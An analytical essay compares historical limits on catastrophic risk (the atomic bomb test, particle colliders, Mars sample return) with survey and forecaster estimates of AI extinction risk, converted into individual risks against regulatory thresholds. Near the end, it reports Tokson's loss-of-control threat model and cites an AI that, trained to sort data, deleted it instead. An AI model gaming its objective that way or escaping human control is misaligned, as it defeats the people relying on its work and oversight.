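In 1942 Edward Teller, one of about eight physicists discussing the bomb in Berkeley, asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse, so a hot enough explosion might start a reaction that spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be head of the Los Alamos laboratory, told his superior, Arthur Compton, about the concern. Hans Bethe studied the problem and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", he recalled in an interview in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

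Emil Konopinski, Teller and a colleague then did a fuller calculation. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would add to a mass of hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation, and assumed the worst wherever the physics was uncertain. The losses were always larger, so the reaction would die out. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds this convincing but points out that their report doesn't contain a probability or any basis for deriving one. The physicists did mention a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and recommended further work.

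The famous number appeared in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck wrote about a conversation with Compton in *American Weekly*. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. Compton told her, she wrote, that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had turned out to be more than about three in a million. "Calculation proved the figures slightly less," she added. Yet she also quotes him as saying, "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis than to run the chance" of ending humanity, which sounds like a refusal to accept any risk at all. (Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.)

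Bethe rejected the number but gave two different explanations for it. In the 1970s he wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". In 2000 he suggested to Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head". Bethe also believed Compton had never seen the calculations. Kent thinks Compton probably did give Buck the figure, because Compton never corrected her account, although he died only three years after it appeared.

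Later work supports Bethe on the physics. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975), by the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, describes a computer model of a 375-megaton explosion in air, with reaction rates set far above the measured ones. In the model, the burning stopped after producing less than 2.5% of the original explosion's energy.

A limit of three in a million looks lenient or strict depending on whether it is expressed as a risk to each person or as total expected deaths. For each person, it is a one-off risk three times the FDA's lifetime threshold for a drug residue, and equal to three years of exposure at the level Britain's HSE regards as broadly acceptable. Across the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, it comes to about 7,000 expected deaths. The physicist Max Tegmark has since recommended Compton's calculation as a model for AI companies.

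### Particle colliders

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory, in New York State, smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Before it started, press reports that it might destroy the planet led the laboratory to ask four physicists for a safety review. One of them was Frank Wilczek, whose comment in *Scientific American* had helped cause the alarm.

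The panel considered three disasters. The collider might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. It might shift empty space into a lower-energy state, a change that would spread through the universe at the speed of light. Or it might produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary nuclei. A negatively charged strangelet could attract nuclei and convert them into more of itself until it consumed the planet.

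In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the final version of their review, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues argue that well-established physics rules out all three disaster scenarios. They also appeal to cosmic rays, which have been colliding at similar energies for billions of years. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have happened in the part of the universe that could have affected us by now, without causing empty space to decay. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ in ten years. Dividing the second number by the first gives a chance of at most 2 × 10⁻³⁶ that RHIC would cause such a decay in that time.

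Strangelets are harder to exclude. A cosmic ray that hits the Moon would throw out fast-moving strangelets, which would probably break up, whereas a collider might make one that was almost at rest. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore looked at cosmic rays that meet nearly head-on in space:

1. Slow strangelets from such collisions would drift into the gas from which stars form, and each would eventually destroy its star in something like a supernova.
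2. A typical galaxy has no more than about five supernovae every thousand years. If strangelets caused at most half that number, the chance that one RHIC-type collision makes a dangerous strangelet is below 10⁻¹⁹.
3. RHIC would make 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year. The risk is therefore below two in a billion a year, or two in 100 million over ten years.

Dar and colleagues concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Kent pointed out that this does not follow. If the risk were as high as the bound allows, the expected number of killer strangelets in that time would be one, which means a 63% chance of at least one. Jaffe and colleagues mention another gap. If strangelets decay quickly, those made in space would vanish before reaching a star, but one made at Brookhaven might still last long enough to do harm.

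The Brookhaven panel based its own bounds on the Moon's survival, and these bounds varied greatly with the assumptions about strangelets. The table shows some of them and the number of deaths that Kent's method implies for a population of six billion.

| Argument | Upper bound over ten years | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, most cautious assumptions, first version | 1 in 10,000 | 600,000 |
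| Moon, most cautious assumptions, revised version | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Supernovae | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Moon, least cautious assumptions, revised version | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |

In the first version, the panel described even the bound of one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the panel removed the phrase, declined to say what upper limit would be acceptable and relied on the theoretical arguments. Kent believed the government had approved the experiment based partly on the original version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again.

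These are upper bounds rather than estimates, and the true risk may well be zero. The Moon's survival isn't very strong evidence for them, because the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving if the risk were exactly at the panel's bound. A bound with the usual 95% confidence would be about three times higher.

### Kent's acceptable risk

Kent's main argument, which concerns the middle of the table, is that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certainty of killing the expected number of people, because rational people are averse to risk and the harm from deaths rises at least in proportion to their number. Most people would ignore a personal risk of two in 100 million, which is about an American's annual chance of dying in a shark attack. But multiplied by the world's population, that risk gives 120 expected deaths, and Kent argues that no government would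 have allowed the collider to run if it were certain to kill exactly 120 people. Álvaro De Rújula, who led CERN's panel, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population.

To find an acceptable bound, Kent started from British guidance on nuclear waste. The National Radiological Protection Board wanted the risk to the people most exposed to a waste site, usually between a few and a few hundred, brought below one in a million a year. Kent took this as a limit on events that kill about five people and scaled it to the whole population:

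10⁻⁶ × 5 / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ a year

Kent considered even this limit too lenient because it leaves out future generations. If ten billion people live at any one time, for 100 years each, and humanity lasts another billion years, extinction would prevent 10¹⁷ lives. That is ten million times the present population, which lowers the limit to 10⁻²² a year. Kent conceded that counting future lives is controversial because it is unclear who would bear the loss.

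Kent departed from the guidance by turning the board's limit on the risk to an individual into a limit on total deaths, using the same proportional rule as the British F-N line. His limit is still over 1,000 times stricter than that line, because he started from a much lower tolerance for small accidents. The board's figure, as a limit on individual risk, would allow a risk 500 times the supernova bound of two in a billion a year, so Kent's case against that bound depends on adding up deaths.

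Kent accepted that a limit based only on deaths ignores an experiment's possible benefits, including the small chance of a discovery that saves many lives. But such benefits could at most justify taking a risk. They wouldn't support the laboratory's claim that the risk was negligible. Others told him that limits like 10⁻¹⁵ would halt science. He replied that nobody had shown this, and that more theory and a gradual series of tests could have lowered RHIC's bound considerably.

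People involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven had also discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is below the natural risk from large asteroids, roughly one in a billion a year. The supernova bound is twice that, so it fails the test. Kent rejects the test because an unavoidable natural danger does not justify imposing an avoidable one. An industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not justify the deaths by saying that far more people die of natural causes.

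CERN avoided saying what probability of disaster would be acceptable when it prepared the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), its particle collider near Geneva. Its management commissioned an update of an earlier safety review from five physicists, four of whom worked in CERN's own theory division. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) calculated that cosmic rays had already produced as many collisions on Earth as about 100,000 LHC programmes would, and found "no basis for any conceivable threat". According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists have never published a probability for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, although Michelangelo Mangano, one of the five, spoke at a conference of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰.

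### When the argument itself may be wrong

A bound of 10⁻⁴⁰ is only as good as the reasoning behind it. In Kent's earlier *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he had warned that even a one-in-a-million chance of error was "alarmingly high" when the question was whether an experiment could destroy the world. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned the point into a formula:

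P(disaster) = P(disaster if argument sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if argument flawed) × P(flawed)

A safety review supplies only the first factor. The supernova argument has about 30 steps, and if each has a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of a flaw is 0.3%. If the risk of disaster given a flaw is one in 100,000 a year, the second half of the formula is three in 100 million, 15 times the published bound. If that risk is only one in ten million, the second half falls to three in ten billion, which is below the bound.

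Ord and colleagues had good reasons to take errors seriously. In 1954 American weapons scientists expected the Castle Bravo test to yield between four and eight megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked what one form of lithium would do. RHIC's safety case also contained a mistake, which Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed in 2005, after the machine had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Their corrected calculation still put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

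Ord and colleagues imagined a society willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. If the world had 6.5 billion people and the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without a separate argument, and wanted a wider group of experts to examine the question.

The physicists' best reply is that a mistake in a proof of safety does not create a way for the world to end. Jaffe and colleagues stress that the assumptions needed to defeat the cosmic-ray bounds would not make dangerous strangelets more likely, and that several independent theoretical arguments would all have to fail. Someone who trusts those arguments will put the risk given a flaw far below that 0.15%. But that confidence comes from the theory, so the cosmic-ray bound adds less assurance than such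 a small number would lead one to expect.

Ord and colleagues agree that independent arguments help, and they praise the analysis of black holes at the LHC for having three layers. First, any black holes the collider made should evaporate. Second, if they did not, they should keep an electric charge, and similar ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago, yet the Earth is still here. Third, if they were stable and neutral, the dangerous kinds would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

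Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues answer that, without any plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. The correction matters little when the estimate is already high. In their example, it might raise 10% to 10.001%, so it does not narrow the gap between regulatory limits and the usual AI estimates.

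### Samples from Mars

NASA's Perseverance rover has been collecting rock on Mars since 2021, in sealed tubes that a later spacecraft could bring to Earth. The best-known safety target for such a mission is a less than one in a million chance of releasing even one unsterilised particle of Martian material into the Earth's environment. An expert group convened by the European Science Foundation (2012) recommended this target to the European Space Agency (ESA), NASA's partner in the plan. According to *So many serious mistakes in NASA's environmental impact statement*, a critical blog post on Science 2.0, the group also held that releasing a particle larger than 0.05 micrometres was "not acceptable under any circumstances". The post objects that even very fine laboratory filters have been tested only down to 0.12 micrometres.

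The one-in-a-million limit applies to the escape of a particle. To cause a disaster, the particle would also have to contain something alive that could survive on Earth, spread and do serious harm. The National Academies' *Mars Sample Return* (1997) concluded that samples were unlikely to contain life as we know it unless they came from sites chosen as possible oases. If, purely for illustration, there were a one-in-1,000 chance that an escaped particle carried living organisms and a one-in-1,000 chance that those organisms caused a global disaster, the limit on the risk of such a disaster would be one in a trillion. Nobody knows the real figures, which is a good reason to set the limit on the escape, where engineers can test seals and sterilisers.

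NASA's 2022 technical standard uses the same event, requiring a mission to avoid harmful contamination through the release of "one or more unsterilized particles", in the wording published by the National Academies. The main clause gives no probability and lets the mission choose among several ways to show that it meets the requirement. In a design that NASA studied in 2024, the samples would travel in a sealed container, which the spacecraft would sterilise with ultraviolet light and place inside a second vessel, so that a single failure would not release anything. Scientists would then have to decide when to let material out of a high-containment laboratory, and *Sample Return* (2026) describes a NASA and ESA team's work on a statistical test for that decision.

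There are no returned Mars samples to contain yet. Congress ended support for the existing return programme in January 2026, and by August there was no approved mission to fetch the sample tubes, as Brown (2026) reports in *The programme to return Perseverance's rock samples from Mars was cancelled*. The obstacle was money. One estimate of the cost had reached about $11 billion, with the samples arriving in 2040. In November NASA announced a new study of how to retrieve them, which will begin in January 2027 and report the following winter, according to *NASA's New Mars Sample Return Effort Detailed* (David, 2026).

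### Who chose the numbers

| Limit | Who chose it | Legal force | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb test: 3 in a million | Compton, if Buck reported him correctly | None | Unknown |
| Colliders: below the asteroid risk, about 1 in a billion a year | Discussed at CERN and Brookhaven | None | Comparison with a natural danger |
| Colliders: well below 10⁻¹⁵ a year | An outside physicist | None | Total deaths |
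| Mars samples: 1 in a million for an escape | Expert advisers to ESA | Advice to an agency | Containment, with no death toll in the limit |

These limits offer little support for a contractualist reading of how people have handled risks to everyone, because none of them began as a judgement about what one person could object to. Kent's comes closest, since it started from a rule protecting individuals, but it then departed from that rule by adding up deaths.

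In each case, the people who judged the risk mostly belonged to the organisation that wanted to go ahead, or worked at its request. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, contrasts this with how American agencies treat private companies, where they often act on a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. When the Department of Energy ran its own collider, no outside regulator set a limit. Johnson found that the law gave citizens almost no way to challenge the decision. The main statute on suing the government for harm lets courts award compensation but not order a project to stop, and compensation would be useless if everyone were dead. He wanted judges to hear such cases before the experiments began. Kent wanted scientists and the public to agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and wanted experts with no stake in the experiment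 to take part.

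## AI extinction estimates as risks to one person

Extinction would kill everyone, so the probability of extinction over a given period is also the risk of dying from it for anyone who would otherwise live through that period. AI extinction estimates are hard to use this way because many cover outcomes other than extinction, some have no stated time period, and all are judgements about something that has never happened.

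### What AI researchers answered in 2023

The most quoted figures come from a survey that Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in the previous year, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, took part. Each received one of three questions, chosen at random, about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

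| Probability that this outcome results from | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers to the first question ranged from 0% to 70%.

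The answers are not quite consistent. Extinction from losing control of AI is one form of extinction from AI advances, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the people asked about control gave a median twice as high. A factor of two matters little when the ratios are in the thousands, but it shows how easily wording can change the estimates.

All three questions also combine death with disempowerment, which includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control over what happens to them. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, published in October 2025, Grace acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the 5% represents literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the share is low. The 5% figure is therefore probably too high as an estimate of one person's risk of death.

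Critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to answer the survey. Grace replies that the invitation did not mention risk, and that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that activists did not produce the result. But since people who had barely considered the subject gave the same median as everyone else, the 5% figure may not reflect much thought.

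In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking for such probabilities, because a single number doesn't show how uncertain and divided researchers are. In the summer of 2024 they asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 researchers who answered, 3% named existential risk and 11% named malicious use. These answers are consistent with a median estimate of 5%, because someone can think extinction has a one-in-20 chance and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening.

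### The forecasting tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 experts and 80 superforecasters about extinction alone. The superforecasters had a record of accurate predictions, mostly short-term ones about politics and economics. The participants wrote out their reasons, worked in teams and tried to persuade one another. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 as 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters.

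Forecasters also disagreed within each group. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) reports that a quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. A quarter of the superforecasters gave 1% or more, and the lowest quarter gave estimates too close to zero to see on the chart. Few forecasters changed their minds, despite months of argument and cash prizes for persuading others.

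Because these forecasts run to 2100, the organisers could not wait to score them and instead rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 short-range questions settled by mid-2025. This gives no obvious reason to prefer either the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% or the experts' 3%.

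### Newer figures

The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the researchers' survey is now three years old. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. In a small prediction market on Manifold, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, traders give a 69% chance that the next survey's median will exceed 5%. They are betting on a survey because a market on extinction itself could never pay the people who bet that it would happen.

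Forecasters have since concentrated on catastrophes short of extinction. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the median expert's answers for two scenarios. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the probability is 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the probabilities for the same years are 1%, 5% and 10%.

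These answers also imply a risk to one person. If a catastrophe kills at least a tenth of humanity, the average person has at least a one-in-ten chance of dying in it. A 10% chance of such an event therefore means a risk of death of at least 1%, and a 2% chance means at least 0.2%. This also suggests that figures for extinction alone leave out part of the danger. Hadshar reports that superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%. If extinction accounts for 0.38 points of that, the other 1.75 points add at least 0.175 percentage points to the average person's risk, nearly half as much as extinction does.

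Another study used a much lower threshold. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 272 experts judged each of 24 AI risks to be more than 5% likely to cause a catastrophe. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) summarises some of their answers as a one-in-five chance, within five years, that AI gains dangerous weapons capabilities or causes harm that could kill millions. Even if every such event killed five million people, the average person's risk of being killed would be 20% × 5 million / 8 billion, or about one in 8,000. A 20% chance of such an event can therefore imply a smaller personal risk than the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction.

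Two other recent results deserve little weight as evidence about the risk. In March 2026, 89 people answered the same questions before and after a talk at Harvard based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that their median estimate rose from about 50% to about 70%, although the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. They had chosen to attend, and their estimates were conditional on AI companies proceeding "largely unimpeded". In November, Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers were between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk doubts that this is an independent judgement, since the models probably learned from what people have written, including the surveys.

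### Individuals at both ends

People in the field call an estimate of the risk from AI a "p(doom)". *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) says the term typically means the probability of human extinction within the 21st century. Others use it for any existential catastrophe, which can include a future where people survive in a permanently worse state, so two people who both say 20% may be predicting different things.

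At the high end, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 99%, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger, at over 95% and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton at 50%.

Some of the best-known figures are for catastrophe rather than extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, as giving a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic". It also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as giving 10–25% for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10% within ten years is more useful here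 because it is specifically about extinction and covers a fixed period.

At the low end, Field reports that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, believes the probability is effectively zero. Lists of p(doom) figures usually put LeCun below 0.01%. Many sceptics give no number. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, calls predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible and doubts that AI can keep improving itself without people, but gives no probability. People who think the whole idea is mistaken have little reason to estimate its probability, so lists of published figures probably lean towards the high end.

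### The conversion

The table includes only estimates for a stated period. For the panel's catastrophe forecasts, it shows the minimum risk of death worked out above. The annual figures assume that the danger is the same every year. The last two columns show the risk over the whole period divided by the American lifetime limits, which are the FDA's one in a million and the EPA's presumptive one in 10,000.

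| Estimate | Outcome | Risk to someone alive throughout | Risk per year | Multiple of 1 in a million | Multiple of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' mean, 100 years | Extinction or disempowerment | 14.4% | 1.6 in 1,000 | 144,000 | 1,440 |
| Hubinger, ten years | Extinction | Over 10% | Over 1 in 100 | Over 100,000 | Over 1,000 |
| Researchers' median, 100 years | Extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 5.1 in 10,000 | 50,000 | 500 |
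| Tournament's AI experts, to 2100 | Extinction | 3% | 3.9 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300 |
| Expert panel, rapid progress, to 2100 | Death in a catastrophe | At least 1% | 1.3 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Superforecasters, to 2100 | Extinction | 0.38% | 4.9 in 100,000 | 3,800 | 38 |
| Expert panel, slow progress, to 2100 | Death in a catastrophe | At least 0.2% | 2.7 in 100,000 | 2,000 | 20 |
| A sceptic's 0.01%, to 2100 | Extinction | 0.01% | 1.3 in a million | 100 | 1 |
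| Superforecasters, to 2030 | Extinction | 0.0001% | 1 in 8 million | 1 | 0.01 |

Every estimate that runs to 2100 or beyond is at least 100 times the FDA's figure. The EPA's limit is higher, and a sceptic's estimate of 0.01% just meets it.

The AI experts' 3% is about four times the British upper limit for the public, which is one in 10,000 *per year*, but the superforecasters' 0.38% is only half of it. A regulator who believed the superforecasters would not have to forbid AI under this limit, though developers would still have to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

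### Age and timing

Hardly anyone alive today will live another 100 years, so most people bear only part of a risk estimated over that period. How much they bear depends on how much longer they would otherwise live and when the danger comes. The next table uses the researchers' median estimate of 5% and, for simplicity, treats all of it as a risk of death.

| Years of life left | Risk constant for 100 years | All within the first 20 years | All within the last 50 years |
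|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 0 |
| 40 | 2% | 5% | 0 |
| 80 | 4% | 5% | 3% |

If the danger is constant over time, a child faces about eight times the risk of someone with ten years left to live. If the danger is more than 50 years away, most of today's adults face none of it, and an argument based on risk to each living person would have to rest mainly on the risk to children.

The forecasters disagree about the timing of the risk as well as its size. The superforecasters placed nearly all of their 0.38% extinction risk after 2030. By their estimate, someone in 2022 who expected to live until 2030 faced a risk of one in a million, exactly the FDA's threshold, while a baby faced most of the 0.38%. In the expert panel's rapid scenario, the danger comes earlier, with the chance of catastrophe around 0.2% a year until 2050 and about half that afterwards. In the slow scenario, the chance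 peaks at just under 0.05% a year between 2030 and 2050.

Regulators usually assume exposure for a whole lifetime, often 70 years. Their limits are therefore most comparable to a young person's risk from AI, and the multiples in the conversion table are too high for most older people.

### Which way the other differences push

The regulatory figures are deliberately high estimates, so the real risk that a limit permits is usually lower. The AI medians have no such margin, so in this respect the comparison understates the risk from AI relative to the regulatory limits. To treat AI the same way, a regulator might use the 75th percentile of the estimates from the tournament's AI experts, 12%, instead of their median, 3%, which would make every multiple four times larger.

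The comparison is too harsh on AI in its scope. An EPA limit covers one category of plant and an FDA limit covers one drug, whereas an AI estimate covers every developer and every use of the technology for decades. If ten developers contributed equally to the experts' 3%, each would be responsible for roughly 0.3%, which is still 30 times the EPA's limit. Each developer's share would fall to one in 10,000 with about 300 equal contributors, and to one in a million with 30,000. The scopes can also be brought closer by adding regulated risks together. A person who takes in traces of 100 substances, each with a risk of one in a million, bears a total risk of about one in 10,000.

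Counting disempowerment as well as extinction inflates the researchers' figures, as explained above, but none of the extinction figures include deaths in smaller catastrophes. Regulators often count cancer cases, not all of which are fatal. Counting only deaths would lower the risks they permit and so slightly widen the gap between those risks and the extinction estimates.

The two kinds of estimate also rest on different assumptions about precautions. The EPA calculates the risk from a plant with specified controls. A forecaster who says 3% has presumably allowed for whatever safety research and regulation seems likely, and half of the 2026 panel's experts thought there was at least an even chance that America, Britain or the EU would block an AI release on safety grounds by 2030. If governments do nothing because a forecast is low, they remove some of the precautions that made it low. The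 relevant figure for deciding whether to regulate is therefore the risk without new rules, which is probably higher.

Suppose that only a fifth of the researchers' 5% refers to extinction and that ten developers share that risk equally. Each developer then imposes a risk of about 0.1%, which is ten times the EPA's limit and 1,000 times the FDA's. These corrections shrink the gap but do not close it. An error large enough to close it would have to be in the estimates themselves.

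### Whether the numbers are reliable enough

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think policymakers should not use the estimates at all. An insurer can predict car accidents because many similar drivers have crashed before. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a devastating asteroid impact because they have observed thousands of small ones and understand the physics. There are no comparable past events and no accepted theory for estimating the chance of extinction from AI. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and in the tournament well-informed people's estimates differed by a factor of 100 or more.

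A forecaster's track record reveals little about whether their estimates of very small risks are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, and so would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. It would take about 100 million forecasts to tell that the first forecaster was better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

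This objection is especially damaging to a comparison with regulatory limits, because those limits lie in the range where a forecaster's exaggeration would go unnoticed. It also limits what one can learn from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. Three-quarters of the forecasters gave over 10% to "extremely bad" outcomes, and their median predictions of progress on tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. That accuracy is evidence that they understand AI progress, but it provides almost no evidence about whether their 10% should have been 0.1%.

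Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are biased upwards, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to forecast it. They leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom must justify the estimate. Some regulators place the burden of proof elsewhere. American law requires the manufacturer of a food additive to show that the additive is safe. Under a similar rule for AI, the lack of a reliable estimate would count against the developer.

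Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, a reply published by Lawfare, argues that governments often have to act on risks they cannot calculate, as with pandemics and genetic modification. He says that when a new technology carries a serious chance of catastrophe, they should choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. He also says that a majority of AI experts put the risk of extinction or its equivalent at 10% or more. Among experts who were asked about losing control, 51.4% gave an estimate that high, but only a minority did with each of the other two question wordings.

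Tokson also thinks that the estimates have some basis in experience. He divides the disaster into three steps and looks for precedents for each:

1. Developers build AI that is more capable than people. Machines already surpass people at chess and many narrower tasks.
2. The AI's goals conflict with human interests. One system, trained to sort data quickly, learned to delete it instead.
3. The more capable party drives the weaker one to extinction. Since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have been dying out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate.

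The risk is the product of the probabilities of the three steps. The precedents make each step easier to take seriously, but they are little help in estimating its probability. If any value from 10% to 90% is defensible for each step, the product could be anything from 0.1% to 73%.

Tokson's argument that governments may act is persuasive, but so is Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that nobody knows the probability of extinction. A policy of avoiding the worst case does not need a probability, so it cannot support a claim that AI is 50,000 times too dangerous. The multiples in the conversion table are best read as what certain groups believe about the risk.

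### How low an estimate must be

The comparison depends only on whether the risk is above the limit, so it doesn't require an exact number. For someone with 70 years to live, the total risk over those years would have to be below 0.7% to satisfy the British upper limit, below 0.01% for the EPA's, and below 0.0001% for the FDA's. If the three steps in Tokson's calculation were equally likely, each would have to be below 4.6% for their product to fall under the EPA's limit of one in 10,000, and below 1% for it to fall under the FDA's limit of one in a million.

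Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, described a p(doom) of 15% as techno-optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor remarked that this was about a thousand times higher than a figure they would describe that way, which implies a figure of about 0.015%. That is about 150 times the FDA's threshold and slightly above the EPA's limit. They did not offer it as an estimate of the risk, but it shows how strict the regulatory limits are by the ordinary standards of this debate.

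People may also give much lower estimates when the question helps them think about small risks. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by the tournament's organisers in which college graduates saw the odds of rare events, such as death by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. A drop of that size would take 5% below one in ten million, well under every limit. AI Impacts replies that a researcher who meant a tiny probability would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%, and that those who have thought most about the subject give similar or somewhat higher figures. Both points are reasonable, but nobody appears to have run the experiment with AI researchers.

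Even a confident sceptic's estimate of the risk may exceed the limits. Suppose someone thinks the risk is zero but allows a one-in-100 chance that the tournament's AI experts are right that it is 3%. That person's overall estimate is 0.03%, three times the EPA's limit. To reach an estimate of one in 10,000, the sceptic would have to give the experts at most a one-in-300 chance of being right. To reach one in a million, that chance could be at most one in 30,000.

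An obvious weakness of this calculation is that anyone could make a risk look high by announcing a large number. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether readers would take them seriously if they predicted an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. Nobody should believe that claim even slightly just because somebody made it. The experts' 3% estimate deserves more weight only if there are good reasons to think developers could build AI more capable than people and lose control of it. A survey can show that many researchers find those reasons plausible, but a regulator would have to examine the reasons themselves.

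## Proposals to hold AI to numerical risk limits

Some critics of the AI companies would set a numerical risk limit now, without waiting for better estimates, and make developers show that they meet it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has named such a limit several times, but his figure has varied.

### Russell's limit

In the interview published as *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, Russell started from a one-in-ten-million annual chance of a nuclear meltdown and put the limit for extinction between one in 100 million and one in a billion a year. According to Koch, in *Germansplaining*, Russell started from one in a million instead at a conference in Munich, set the limit for extinction at one in 100 million and said the risk from AI was ten million times higher. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* reports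 that he compared AI with asteroids in pre-trial testimony in December 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and said people would accept a risk "closer to 1 in 100 million per year".

Neither of his nuclear figures is a real limit on meltdowns. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* gives the NRC's benchmark for core damage as one in 10,000 per reactor per year and describes the French threshold as ten times stricter. Meltdowns have happened more often than either rate. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five cores melted at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima alone, or one for every 4,000 reactor-years.

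Russell's figures fit large releases of radioactive material much better, and he could correct his premise by referring to those instead. Britain's HSE aimed for no more than one such release in ten million years of a reactor's operation, and Behrens and Özcan give a figure of one in a million per year for American plants.

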